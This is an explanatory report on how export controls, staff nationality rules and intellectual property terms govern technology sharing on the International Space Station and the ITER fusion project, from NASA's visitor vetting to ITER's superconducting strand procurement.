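NASA and its partners wanted to encrypt the commands they sent from the ground, so that no outsider could control part of the station. By 1999 NASA, Europe and Japan had agreed to use the same American technology. Europe and Japan were considering a draft agreement under which they would protect the technology as strictly as the United States did and buy equipment from a list of sources approved by the US standards institute. NASA would help them choose the hardware, develop software and manage the keys. NASA had not yet exported anything or applied for a licence.

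NASA officials told GAO that they would leave Russia out of any encryption licence, and that both countries preferred their own systems. The two would still send data between the ground and the station through common infrastructure, but each could protect its own commands without learning how the other's encryption worked. This arrangement suited a station in which each partner mostly controls its own modules, but it would not work for a component that both had to operate with the same keys.

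### Seven export systems at ITER

For the International Space Station, NASA could write one plan for its own exports. But ITER's seven members supply one machine, each under its own export law, and the ITER Organization cannot grant or waive a licence for any of them. If one system combines Japanese, American and Chinese design data, officials in all three countries may have a say in who sees the combined drawings.

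ITER's Council set up its Export Control Working Group in June 2008, according to the ITER Organization's *The challenge of export control*. The group brought together about twenty people from governments, Domestic Agencies and licensing authorities. Its first chair was Michael Roberts, an American official who had worked on ITER since its conception. ITER's legal adviser, Harry Tuinder, described the group's meetings as "all about coordination". Thirty ITER staff attended the first awareness training in early 2009. The ITER Organization also has an internal export control board, in which France takes part as the host state.

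The group's main practical task was to compare the members' control lists. These overlap because governments coordinate them in bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they are not identical. Suppliers could use the harmonised list that ITER planned in 2010 to learn early that a part would need a licence, but the licensing authorities could still disagree.

In December 2013, Maas gave a rare count of the paperwork: the ITER Organization had issued 20 end-user certificates and received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions. He did not say how many documents contained controlled information or how many requests governments had refused, so the figures measure the workload but give little indication of the results. The totals have probably grown a great deal since then, because much of the machine had yet to arrive. Europe shipped the first of its five vacuum vessel sectors,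 a 440-tonne component, only in 2024.

An end-user certificate also limits the ITER Organization. Once it has promised an exporting government not to pass an item on, it may need that government's consent before giving the item to another member's contractor. Each such promise makes it harder to treat the members' engineers as a single team.

Commerce had put the exhaust system in the residual class, EAR99, which Hollis and Maynard wrote covered specifically American work on ITER. Los Alamos, an American supplier, nevertheless held two licences for sharing technology with ITER. One covered development work on refrigeration units and on storing hydrogen isotopes in metal compounds, and the other covered safety analysis of the whole tritium plant. Both subjects fell under list entries for tritium facilities, so the ruling on the exhaust system did not exempt work on the systems connected to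 it.

Export control lists also change during a project that lasts decades. When Hollis and Maynard returned in 2015 to an assessment from 2012, two of the entries it cited were no longer on the list, and they had to ask the laboratory's export office why. The Commerce Department had deleted 14 nuclear entries in 2013 and left those items to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Los Alamos had worked on tritium plants since the early 1970s but had no general guidance on export controls for such work until this review. ITER has to follow such changes in seven legal systems.

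### American space rules since 2014

The rules that NASA applied in the 1990s have since become looser, mainly for allies. In May 2014 the State Department (2014) rewrote the Munitions List's category for spacecraft as part of moving items to the Commerce list. The changes for radiation-hardened microcircuits took effect sooner than the rest. Commerce would probably now handle parts like those NASA sent to Russia in 1997, but they could still need a licence.

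After items moved to Commerce licensing, the Defense Technology Security Administration extended its control plan guidelines to cover Commerce licences in November 2018. Some meetings face stricter rules than the item's classification would suggest. For example, American and foreign staff who meet under a Commerce licence at a launch site during a launch campaign also need a State licence and a Pentagon monitor.

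Commerce also has a licence exception for urgent supplies to the station, since an ordinary licence application might not be approved in time. The text in force in June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers station items that a supplier must deliver to a launch site within 45 days of receiving the full specifications. The items may go to France, Japan, Kazakhstan or Russia if a supply launch is due there. Only people involved in the launch may have access to them, and anyone on Commerce's list of restricted recipients may not. If the launch slips, the item may stay near the site for six months, with one possible extension. The exception does not cover parts that a foreign manufacturer would build into something else.

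On 23 October 2024 the two departments published four more rules, which Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024), a law firm's summary, described as the first significant update since 2014. Commerce put two of them out as final or interim final rules, and Zhang (2024), in *US Relaxing Space Export Controls*, reported what they meant for NASA:

- Some spacecraft components can go without a licence to most EU and NATO countries and to allies such as Japan. Less sensitive items, including certain sensors and flight cables, can go almost anywhere except China, Russia and Venezuela.
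- The exception for US government agencies explicitly covers exports under NASA's Space Act Agreements, of which it has more than 600 with foreign organisations.
- A classification that had covered only items for the space station now includes commercial space habitats, so companies building its successors can use similar rules.
- Spacecraft that dock with or service others no longer need a licence for Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

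In the other two rules, the State Department proposed removing spacecraft with ordinary commercial docking systems from ITAR and exempting four NASA programmes from licensing, including the Orion crew capsule and a planned station near the Moon. Launch vehicles would stay controlled because the same technology can deliver weapons. According to the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024), the Munitions List should contain items that give "a critical military or intelligence advantage".

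State revised the Munitions List again in 2025, effective 15 September, but the space proposals remained unfinished. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, a commentary by a former White House space official who now runs a company and argues for looser controls in general, reports that industry had criticised State's draft for setting limits that ignored what foreign firms already sold. It also says that the United States had for decades treated an international presumption against missile-related exports as a ban, even for close allies.

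*The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), issued by the White House on 20 August 2026, gives State and Commerce 120 days, until 18 December 2026, to update export controls "as appropriate" so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies and partners. It requires another update every two years. Boucher (2026) reported in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open* that even Canada, a station partner since the start, has to wait until the December deadline to learn its status under the new policy.

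## Staff from other member states

A control plan lists the people who may see each controlled item. Whether someone can be listed depends on their nationality, employer and legal status. A German engineer with permanent residence in the United States counts as American under ITAR while she works for a US company, but as foreign if she represents a German one. A German engineer on a temporary work visa is foreign in either job. The status of the person sharing the information matters too, because a NASA civil servant can give European partners some data that an American contractor needs approval to share. This difference led to a dispute on the space station that peaked in 2007.

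### The dispute over Europe's cargo ship

In spring 2007, NASA was about to begin training for the first flight of the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed European cargo ship built to supply the station and due to launch that year. NASA wanted its contractors to train with their European counterparts, but under ITAR each contractor first needed a TAA signed by the foreign parties. Some of the station's partners were refusing to sign, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews, which interviewed NASA and European Space Agency (ESA) officials.

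Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon had a standard form, so the companies wrote the agreements themselves, and some made the terms as restrictive as they could. André Farand, ESA's export control specialist, said ten companies would send ten agreements, often substantially different. Any change, even a new address, took months to get through the State Department and the Pentagon.

Some drafts covered only Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, where ESA's station directorate worked, although the agency had 17 member states. If ESA had signed them as written, the directorate could not have discussed the contractor's data with ESA headquarters in Paris or with a Spanish colleague. The Spanish colleague was Farand's hypothetical example, but some of ESA's contractors had already signed agreements that left ESA out, and could not talk to the agency.

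The station's treaty normally treats ESA and the European partner states as one recipient, but it leaves exchanges between companies to national law, so the American firms did not have to treat them that way. Farand thought that some of the firms had little experience with international organisations and did not know how to react.

ESA's second objection concerned immunity. Its officials are international civil servants, with the same kind of legal protection as staff of the United Nations or the OECD. Some drafts would have overridden ESA's immunity from certain US laws, and ESA refused to sign them because doing so would set a precedent.

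Farand also argued that the treaty already governed transfers between the agencies' civil servants. ESA had relied on this for 15 years without trouble, he said, until 2004, when American companies asked it to sign TAAs for its Columbus laboratory module. The argument was sound for transfers between officials but did not apply to NASA's contractors.

### How much harm the dispute did

NASA's administrator, Mike Griffin, wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in December 2006 asking for simpler procedures, but had received no reply by 5 April 2007. He said ITAR made it hard for the partners to get timely information about systems they had to operate together. In a February report to Congress, a task force NASA had set up to study threats to the station also urged the State Department to exempt some contractors before the flight.

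NASA's fallback was to train its own civil servants, whom ITAR exemptions allowed to share certain technical data with foreigners and give them other help. On 28 March William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's human spaceflight operations, said that training was the only issue and that civil servants could support the flight. But a week later he wrote that the restrictions had caused inefficiencies and distracted staff from training and writing procedures, and that a team of civil servants alone would provide less support than NASA wanted. Even if the partners signed within several months, the contractors might join too late to train.

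The Europeans were annoyed but described less damage. Farand said ESA had signed an agreement whenever refusing would clearly have caused a delay and extra cost. He knew of no case where ESA's resistance had long delayed a major station deliverable. When SpaceNews asked John Hall, NASA's ITAR specialist, for a specific example of harm, he replied in almost the same words as Griffin's letter, which described a potential effect on the schedule.

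Each side had reasons to describe the harm as it did. NASA wanted relief from the rules without suggesting that the flight was at risk, and ESA did not want its refusals to look like the cause of a delay. Even so, neither side pointed to a missed deadline. The dispute took up staff time and left fewer people trained for the mission. NASA could limit the damage because its civil servants could learn the work, which is not an option when only companies have the expertise.

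Farand said that companies were taking over more of the contact between the two agencies and that ESA had accepted it could not avoid TAAs in the exploration programme then under discussion.

### ITER's staff and their governments

The ITER agreement is meant to make staff independent of their home states. Under Article 7 of the agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the duties of the Director-General and the staff are "exclusively international in character". They may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority, and the members may not try to influence them. A Chinese engineer on the staff at Cadarache therefore answers to the Director-General rather than the Chinese government.

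The ITER Organization employs some of its staff directly, and its members second, or lend, the rest. Neither group may take instructions from a government. Seconded staff count towards a member's in-kind contribution, as magnets or pumps do, even though the member must give up control over them. Members may also send visiting researchers, but the agreement does not define them as staff, so the ban on taking instructions does not cover them.

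Appointments last up to five years, so many staff can expect to work for an employer in their home country again. Article 7 does not stop them from using what they learned at ITER. It protects ITER's decisions from government influence but was not written to stop governments from acquiring technology.

ITER must appoint staff for their qualifications and distribute posts adequately among its members in relation to their contributions, but the agreement sets no quotas. Europe, which pays the largest share, can expect far more posts than China or the United States, but every member can expect some. The Council must appoint the Director-General and adopt the staff regulations unanimously, so a member could block a rule that kept its citizens out of a sensitive department. Members could still withhold their own technology from such a department under Article 20.

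The agreement also requires each member to host a field team of ITER staff, which the ITER Organization runs under an agreement with that member. If an American supplier explained controlled technology to foreign staff on a team in the United States, the rule on deemed exports would apply.

American officials recognized that people working on ITER could still have ties with home. Oak Ridge National Laboratory said in a 2012 notice that the extra requirements for partners' representatives with links to institutions of concern came from the part of the EAR that covers who receives an item and how they will use it. The requirements also applied to suppliers that dealt with ITER indirectly. The laboratory strongly advised suppliers to contact the Commerce Department before sending any equipment or related technology to the ITER Organization or its partners.

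The notice named no partner, institution or representative, and reported no leak. The people it described represented the partners and may not have been ITER staff, in which case Article 7 did not apply to them. The same check could also flag a seconded engineer whose home employer was on one of the American lists, even if the engineer had promised to take no instructions.

### Whether an international official is still a foreign national

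The available evidence suggests that an international official still counts as foreign under the US rule on deemed exports. A job with an international organisation does not give a person US citizenship, permanent residence or protected status, any of which would exempt them. A French citizen who works for ESA or ITER would therefore still count as French when an American engineer shows her a controlled drawing.

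Practice at both organisations is consistent with this reading. The American laboratories needed licences to transfer technology to the ITER Organization even though it was an international body, and the licences had to take account of its staff. In 2007 ESA argued that the treaty already covered transfers between officials and that it could not sign away its immunity, but it did not argue that its officials had stopped being foreign.

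Immunity protects an official from legal action but does not change their nationality. Article 12 of ITER's agreement gives staff the immunities they need to do their jobs, and these apply in every member's territory. Immunity can be waived where it would impede justice, but only if the Council decides unanimously that the waiver would not harm ITER or its members. If American prosecutors accused an ITER engineer of passing on a protected design as part of his official work, any member, including the engineer's own country, could in principle keep the case out of court by voting against a waiver.

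The American who showed him the design would have no such immunity. US law places the duty to obtain a licence on the exporter, so a company cannot use the recipient's immunity as a defence. A government that doubts it could prosecute the recipient also has a reason to be stricter about granting the licence.

Immunity at ITER is also limited because staff must obey French law on a list of subjects that includes health and safety, radiation, nuclear substances and protection against malicious acts. The list does not name export control.

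### What astronauts may do with protected data

The station's crew live among equipment that several governments control, so escorts and locked rooms cannot practically keep them from seeing it. Instead, the Code of Conduct for the International Space Station Crew limits what they may do with the information. The partners' most senior joint board approved the code on 15 September 2000, six weeks before the first long-stay crew launched. NASA adopted it as a federal regulation, and eCFR's *Part 1214—Space Flight* has the version in force in July 2026.

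Under the Code, crew members may use data marked or otherwise identified as export-controlled only for their station duties. The same applies to commercially confidential data that the owner has marked. The Code does not list data that an astronaut may not see because of nationality. A Russian cosmonaut can therefore read a marked American procedure when the job requires it. The mission commander must enforce the procedures for keeping information secure. Unlike most of the Code, the rules on information still apply after a crew member's mission ends.

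The crew also produce new data in orbit, which nobody could have marked in advance. According to *The Code of Conduct for International Space Station Crews* (2001), an ESA article reprinted by SpaceRef, the negotiators decided that the space agency or the owner of an experiment should tell astronauts which new data to mark, because leaving the decision to the astronauts would burden them too much. They thereby extended the marking rule in Article 19 to data that nobody planned to send to another partner, which they thought necessary because people from several partners were on board together.

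Data that are neither export-controlled nor confidential remain free to use, even if few people outside the programme have them. An astronaut can publish them in a book. As with documents on the ground, protection depends on someone recognising sensitive information and saying so in time.

Nationality came up when the partners negotiated whether the commander should have authority over experiments. One agency argued that NASA might then object to a commander who was not American if a mission carried sensitive experiments. The partners gave the commander the authority but added a sentence confirming that a citizen of any partner state could hold the post. They treated this authority as a matter of safety, not as a right to dispose of another partner's equipment.

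Each partner made the Code binding on its own crew. ESA asked its astronauts to agree to it in writing as members of its staff, Russia planned to have cosmonauts sign it individually, and Canada planned a cabinet order. NASA requires foreigners it sends to the station to sign an agreement to follow the Code. A crew member provided by NASA who wilfully breaks the Code could face a fine or up to a year in prison. The partners' joint disciplinary policy is milder and mentions the loss of future flight assignments as a penalty.

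### How NASA approves a foreign visitor

On the ground, NASA uses control plans to limit what foreign visitors may see, but a visitor first needs approval to enter at all, or to log in from abroad. NASA described the procedure in the December 2016 edition of its export control manual:

1. The person requesting access enters the visitor's details in an agency database. The form asks how long the visitor has lived or worked in the United States, and whether the visitor needs missile technology or detailed ITAR data on design or manufacturing. If so, the requester must give details of the State Department licence.
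2. A NASA sponsor checks for signs that a visit or export isn't what it seems. The manual's examples include a request for 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts.
3. A visit coordinator at the NASA centre checks the documents and the visa. If the visitor was born in a designated country or is its citizen, a counterintelligence agent sees the request first.
4. The centre's export control staff check the visitor and the visitor's employer against lists of sanctioned, wanted and restricted people and organisations. They refuse a visitor who matches an entry, unless the match is a mistake, access restrictions can deal with the risk, or NASA grants a waiver.
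5. Headquarters reviews some requests, including all those involving a designated country. An official responsible for that country considers foreign policy, and headquarters' own export control staff repeat the checks.
6. The visit coordinator gives the final approval. For a long visit, the centre takes fingerprints and a photograph and checks the visitor's criminal record before issuing a badge.

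Approvals almost always come with conditions, which the sponsor and the person who made the request are responsible for following. The visa must also fit the purpose of the visit. Visiting researchers normally need a student, work or exchange visa, and cannot work at NASA on a business or tourist visa. Requests for exchange visitors whom NASA itself sponsors always go to headquarters, whatever the visitor's nationality. The division that runs export control also manages that exchange programme, according to *OIIR Export Control*, a page of NASA's international relations office.

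NASA considers birthplace, which makes its procedure stricter than export law. An engineer who was born in Iran but has held only French citizenship counts as French under both the EAR and the ITAR, but NASA would still send his request to counterintelligence and headquarters. He would face more scrutiny and probably a longer wait, though his birthplace would not automatically rule him out.

### Limits on Chinese nationals

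The Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011. It is a condition on NASA's funding, so Congress has to repeat it in new spending laws. The text for the 2026 financial year, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a new law specifically authorises it. NASA also may not pay to host official Chinese visitors at any facility it owns or uses. Both chambers passed the bill in January 2026.

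To get an exception, NASA must consult the FBI and certify that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or information that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification, with a list of the main participants, to Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity.

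The amendment covers cooperation between two countries and does not mention individual scientists' nationality. A notice about the James Webb Space Telescope, reprinted by Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, describes how NASA applied it in August 2026. If all the investigators on a proposal are based in China, or in China and the United States, they can win observing time but no funding. This rule would not cover a proposal that also had an investigator in Germany. A Chinese citizen working at a German university would count as based in Germany.

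NASA went further in September 2025 and restricted people by citizenship. *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025), from AIP's science policy newsletter FYI, summarised a Bloomberg report that NASA had barred Chinese nationals from its programmes even if they held US visas. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, those affected lost access to computer systems and meetings from 5 September. AFP's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025) reported that Chinese nationals had previously been able to work on NASA research as contractors or students, though not as staff.

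NASA confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its facilities, materials and network. When the newsletter asked for details and the number of people affected, NASA only repeated its statement. Under export law, many of these people could have kept working, because a Chinese student may see published data and most unlisted technology. The new restrictions applied regardless of how sensitive the work was. The telescope notice eleven months later had no equivalent restrictions and let astronomers in China compete for observing time.

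The Wolf Amendment covers only NASA and the White House science office, so it does not stop the Energy Department's laboratories from working with Chinese engineers on ITER. But in 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from entering the non-public areas of the department's nuclear security laboratories without a waiver. Two of these laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, take part in the US ITER project, so a Chinese or Russian colleague from ITER would need a waiver to enter the non-public areas of either site.

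The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, also tightened its rules in 2026. It had approved work with restricted Chinese institutions case by case, but in July it moved to a complete ban that also covered the institutions' employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The ban depends on the employer, so it does not cover a Chinese citizen at an unlisted university.

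The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency and to federally funded scientists. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relied on Washington Post reporting, reports nearly half a million public comments. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88% negative. A temporary spending law delayed the rule from October to December 2026. Because ITER has seven members, the rule's effect on the project would depend partly on whether it applied only to bilateral work, as the Wolf Amendment does.

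## In-kind procurement and who keeps the know-how at ITER

ITER's members supply most of the machine by building parts at home and shipping them finished, so they do not have to show foreign engineers how their factories work. How much of a factory's know-how still leaves the country depends on the contract for each component, how much of the design the technical specification fixes, and the intellectual property annex to the ITER Agreement.

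### One instrument from allocation to acceptance

ITER's members divided the machine among themselves component by component, as Devred, Backbier and colleagues explain in *Challenges and Status of ITER Conductor Production*. The American share includes a toroidal interferometer/polarimeter, which measures the plasma's density by passing laser beams through it.

For each package of in-kind parts, the ITER Organization signs a contract called a Procurement Arrangement with a Domestic Agency, which then signs its own contracts with companies. Minihane's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012) covers this instrument and two related items. Under it, the American agency, US ITER, receives no money from ITER but earns credit towards the American share as it reaches milestones. The instrument counts for about €2.7 million at the exchange rate in Farineau's *ITER Project* (2011), a set of ITER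 Organization slides.

ITER first sends the United States a technical specification that defines what US ITER must supply and which tests the supplied items must pass. US ITER starts sending information back before it has chosen a supplier. Under the management rules in Minihane's *5.5.P4.US.01 Annex A* (2012), US ITER must tell ITER how it will run the tender at least 20 working days before the tender begins, and ITER must approve the selection criteria and the intellectual property terms. An ITER representative may then advise on the technical merits of the bids after signing a confidentiality certificate. A company that describes its methods in a bid may therefore show them to an international official before it has won any work.

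US ITER is responsible for the preliminary and final design, and ITER organises the design reviews. The two exchange computer models of the design and its interfaces, so ITER learns the instrument's internal design as well as how it connects to the machine.

Less information crosses the border during manufacturing. Each supplier writes a manufacturing and inspection plan and may not start production until ITER accepts it. US ITER and ITER mark the operations that their inspectors want to attend. The plan lists the operations but does not necessarily explain how to carry them out. Final records must be in English, while a supplier's own procedure specifications need a translation only if ITER asks for one. The translation rule would matter little to an American firm, but it suggests that ITER does not expect to read most of a supplier's working instructions.

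ITER's engineers may visit the factory after accepting confidentiality obligations, but US ITER escorts them on site and manages all their contact with suppliers. Agencies from other members have similar access if their parts connect to the instrument. European engineers could claim this access because a European camera system sits in the same port of the reactor. Some visitors also need an American export licence. If ITER doubts the quality of the work, it can request an extra inspection, but it must give its reasons and agree the date with US ITER.

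US ITER obtains any export licence for the finished instrument and ships it to Cadarache with its control software, test tools and spare parts. Testing continues there with American help, covering the optics, electrical connections, data system and vacuum leaks. ITER learns from the results whether the instrument works, but little about how the factory made it. US ITER remains responsible for manufacturing faults for up to two years.

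### How far the specification fixes the design

Farineau's slides divide ITER's specifications by who does the design work:

- Functional specification. ITER states what the part must do, and the Domestic Agency and its suppliers design it.
- Detailed design. ITER supplies the concept, and the agency works out the details.
- Build-to-print. ITER supplies the detailed design, and the agency does only the shop design, meaning the drawings and plans that the factory needs to make the part.

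The arrangement for the laser instrument is close to the functional type, because US ITER carries out both design stages.

The type of contract affects which way technology moves. Under a functional specification, the maker's design may reach ITER, but the maker receives little technology in return. Under a build-to-print contract, the maker receives someone else's finished design. Devred and colleagues give the example of ITER's 31 feeders, which China builds to ITER's design. The feeders carry current and coolant to the magnets and contain more than 600,000 parts. Their 60 superconducting current leads extend a design that CERN developed for the Large Hadron Collider, so a Chinese supplier learned from European work.

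A build-to-print manufacturer has few design secrets to protect, because ITER already has the drawings and could give them to another factory, but it keeps what it learns about producing the part reliably. A functional specification is safer for a member that wants to protect a superior design, provided ITER can judge the result without knowing the method.

### Eight makers of one superconducting wire

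ITER tested this on a large scale with the superconducting wire, or strand, for the 18 toroidal field coils, which surround the plasma chamber. Six members supplied it: China, the European Union, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. According to Farineau's slides, they signed their Procurement Arrangements between November 2007 and June 2009.

*Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production* (Vostner, Jewell and Pong, 2017) describes the specification for ITER's Nb3Sn strand. The strand had to be 0.82 millimetres thick and carry more than 190 amperes at 4.2 kelvin in a field of 12 tesla. The specification also limited the energy the strand lost when the magnetic field changed, but it did not prescribe the internal layout or the production process.

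Eight makers qualified to supply superconducting strand. Cold Facts' *ITER Superconductor Production Nears Completion* (2015) counts nine because it includes strand for the central solenoid, the magnet at the centre of the machine. All the makers drew a metal billet containing niobium, copper and tin into a thin wire. Four of the eight used the bronze process, in which the tin is part of a bronze alloy, and four used the internal-tin process, in which the tin is pure.

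Internal-tin strand carried 240 to 315 amperes, while bronze strand carried 190 to 255. Bronze strand generally lost less energy when the magnetic field changed, and ITER raised the limit on these losses for some internal-tin makers who asked. All eight strands could go into the machine, although they would have been more alike if all had been made by a single best process.

#### Testing without knowing the process

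Each maker tested its own strand, and a reference laboratory chosen by its Domestic Agency tested neighbouring samples. The laboratories checked every sample at first and about a quarter by the end. *World-Wide Benchmarking of ITER Nb3Sn Strand Test Facilities* reports that 19 participants from the six members tested strand samples, including some that CERN prepared for all of them, to make the measurements comparable.

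These checks caught at least one error. One maker's energy loss readings were always about 50 kilojoules per cubic metre lower than its reference laboratory's. CERN repeated the measurements and agreed with the laboratory. Vostner and colleagues concluded that the maker was breaking contacts between the filaments when it prepared its samples. ITER could find the mistake by comparing measurements, without knowing how the maker produced the wire.

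Each cable combines 900 superconducting strands with 522 copper ones inside a steel tube. Good strand did not guarantee a good cable, because the way the strands twist together affects the cable's performance. Each strand design therefore had to pass a test in a full-size cable at SULTAN, a facility in Villigen, Switzerland. Devred and colleagues call it the only place in the world that could test such cables.

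The test raised the current to 68,000 amperes and lowered it 1,000 times. The cable then had to stay fully superconducting up to at least 5.8 kelvin. Samples from all six members met this standard before mass production. During production, SULTAN tested samples from about a quarter of the cable lengths. *Performance analysis of the toroidal field ITER production conductors* (Breschi, Macioce and Devred, 2017) found that bronze cables averaged 6.0 kelvin after the 1,000 cycles and internal-tin cables 6.4. One early Japanese production sample had failed, and a coil manufacturer was to use that cable for winding practice. Devred and colleagues thought the sample was probably at fault, not the cable.

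#### What other members could still learn

The ITER Organization collected the results in an online database that kept each maker's data confidential. By 2013 the database had about 150 users, and ITER had used it to clear about 6,900 production checkpoints over four years. In their published analysis, Vostner and colleagues call the makers A to H.

The makers were only partly anonymous. The same article prints cross-sections of all eight strands with the makers' names. Devred and colleagues report the cable tests by country, which identifies the makers in China, Korea and Russia because each had only one. Cables with Russian strand improved slightly during the test, unlike most of the others. Breschi and colleagues attribute this to an unusually thick and rough chromium coating, which researchers had found under a microscope. Russia had delivered a finished product under a functional specification,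 but foreign scientists could still work out why it performed well.

ITER also learned more when production went wrong, because it asked makers to investigate when too many wires broke. One maker traced a sudden rise in breakages to a change in its factory layout. When another measure of its strand's quality slipped, the same maker found a problem in an early stage of filament production. The makers kept their processes, but ITER's engineers learned much about what could disrupt production.

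The central solenoid required more sharing of know-how. Japan was responsible for the solenoid's cable, and the first two test samples lost performance as the current cycled, one of them unacceptably. In 2010 the ITER Organization began comparing cable arrangements with the help of US ITER and an American strand maker, Oxford Superconducting Technology. A design with much shorter twists kept its performance. Japan then made new samples with similar twists and strand from three Japanese companies, and they passed. Several countries had shared the cable layout, but the Japanese companies could keep their own processes for drawing the strand.

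ITER members sometimes bought parts of their in-kind contributions from foreign suppliers. The European agency bought some of its strand from Oxford Superconducting Technology, which also supplied the United States. According to the ITER Organization's *F4E and US ITER share Nb3Sn strand supplier*, the partners agreed on a common strand design and kept each other informed. Korea paid Europe's supplier to put Korean cable into steel tubes. These choices saved work, but the members that bought abroad gained less manufacturing experience.

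### What the intellectual property annex requires

The annex to the ITER Agreement, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, decides what members must license to one another. Article 1 separates two kinds of property:

- Background intellectual property is what somebody developed or acquired before the agreement came into force, or outside its scope.
- Generated intellectual property is what a member, its Domestic Agency, a supplier or the ITER Organization produces in carrying out the agreement.

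Patents and secrets can fall into either category. A secret counts as intellectual property only if it is unpublished, it is documented, and its owner has kept it confidential.

Article 2 makes each member responsible for its suppliers. Members must write the annex into their contracts, identify the background property their suppliers will use, and tell the other members about new intellectual property they come to own. Article 3 lets members translate, copy and distribute information from the project, such as published data and reports, for non-commercial purposes. Article 4 contains the main licensing rules.

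Under Articles 5 and 6, the ITER Organization owns what its staff invent at work, including staff seconded by members, and must license those inventions free of charge to all seven members for fusion research. For example, if a Chinese engineer on loan to Cadarache invents a better valve, ITER owns the invention.

Under Article 7, a member that patents an invention from the project must tell the others. If it decides not to seek protection in some country, ITER may do so instead. If partners create something together and their contributions cannot be separated, they own it jointly. Under Article 8, the European side must give the other members all the relevant information from dismantling the reactor, but the annex does not cover inventions France makes at that stage. Under Article 9, licences survive the end of the agreement and the withdrawal of a member, so a state that left ITER would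 keep the licences it had received and would have to honour those it had granted.

### A cable maker with two old secrets and a new one

Suppose a Korean company makes cable for ITER. It has three things that competitors would like:

- a patent on the layout of the cable, from 2001
- a secret furnace schedule from 2003, written down in its files, which sets how long and how hot to bake the metal
- a new process that reduces breakages, which it develops in 2011 under its ITER contract

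In this example, the patent and the furnace schedule are background property, and the new process is generated property. The cable incorporates both background items, and ITER needs them to operate or repair the machine.

| | Running ITER | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old patent | Free licence for the ITER Organization (4.2.2) | Free licence for all members, which may pass it on to research institutes and universities (4.2.2) | The company tries to sell the cable on reasonable terms or offer a licence (4.2.5) |
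| Old furnace schedule | Free licence for the ITER Organization only, in confidence (4.2.3) | The company tries to offer a paid licence or sell the cable (4.2.4) | The company tries to sell the cable on reasonable terms or offer a licence (4.2.5) |
| New process | Free licence for the ITER Organization (4.1.2) | Free licence for all members, which may pass it on within their territory (4.1.2) | The company must offer all members a licence, for which it may charge (4.1.3) |

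The annex places the duty to license on the member, "acting through a Domestic Agency or Entity", so Korea has to make sure through its contract that the company complies. The free licences are irrevocable. They are also non-exclusive, so the company can still use its own technology and license it to others.

The furnace schedule gets the most protection. The company must mark it as confidential and hand it over under a confidentiality arrangement. ITER may use it only for purposes such as building, operating and repairing the machine, or meeting safety and quality requirements, and must pay compensation for misuse. Other members cannot demand the schedule. The company has only to use its "best efforts" to offer a licence or supply the cable, so it can meet a request from a Chinese or American laboratory by selling it cable.

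ITER might not get the schedule of factory temperatures, because the licence in Article 4.2.3 covers secrets that ITER needs for particular purposes, and a temperature that matters only inside the factory may not qualify. Although a strand maker can keep these temperatures secret, it could hardly withhold the heat treatment for the finished coil, which the coil manufacturer has to know. Manufacturers in Europe and Japan wind all the toroidal field coils, including those with cable from Russia, China, Korea and the United States, and the eight strands need several different heat treatments.

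The company has less control over the new process. It owns the process and may patent it, but must license it to every member, even if it keeps the process secret instead. It can charge for commercial fusion use, but must offer members terms at least as good as those it gives others. If it has licensed the process to nobody else, there are no terms to compare, and the annex sets no price, so the company could make its first offer expensive without openly refusing.

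The annex encourages sharing for uses outside fusion but does not require it. If the new process also improved the magnets in medical scanners, the company could refuse to license it to competitors for that use. The agreement's exception for export law also applies to all of these licences.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The annex covers secret know-how only in "written or otherwise documented form", but much of a factory's know-how is undocumented. Vostner and colleagues describe a strand maker that steadily got more usable wire from each billet because its staff gained experience in "pointing", a step in drawing the wire, and wasted less metal. Several other makers improved in the same way.

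The staff gained this skill on an ITER contract, so a written account of it would be generated intellectual property, and the other members could claim a licence to it. If nobody wrote it down, the maker would have no obligation to share it. A licence would transfer little of the skill in any case, because another factory would have to hire the workers or send its own people to watch them.

The definition gives companies a reason to write down little about new techniques. ITER's quality rules work against this by requiring suppliers to write manufacturing plans and keep test records, but a plan can list an operation without describing the skill behind it. The know-how most useful to a competitor may therefore be the hardest to claim under the annex.

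### Declaring secrets before the contract

A company has an incentive to call a new process old because the difference between old and new intellectual property matters so much to it. ITER therefore asks for a list of old, or background, property in advance. Under the American Procurement Arrangement, US ITER must tell ITER what background property a supplier will use before it awards the contract, and must list secrets separately.

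A supplier that later remembers an item missing from the list has to prove that the item existed and explain why the supplier did not mention it earlier. ITER then decides whether to add it. Grammatico, an ITER legal adviser, notes in the presentation *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (2013) that suppliers therefore cannot declare after the contract starts that their reports are confidential because they contain know-how or trade secrets. They must declare these and agree them with ITER before the award.

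The rule protects ITER from a supplier that delivers a report and then forbids anyone to use it. Its weakness is that a cautious company can protect itself by declaring broadly, and ITER may find it hard to judge a claim about a secret it has not seen. The arrangement requires evidence for late claims but does not mention any for claims made on time.

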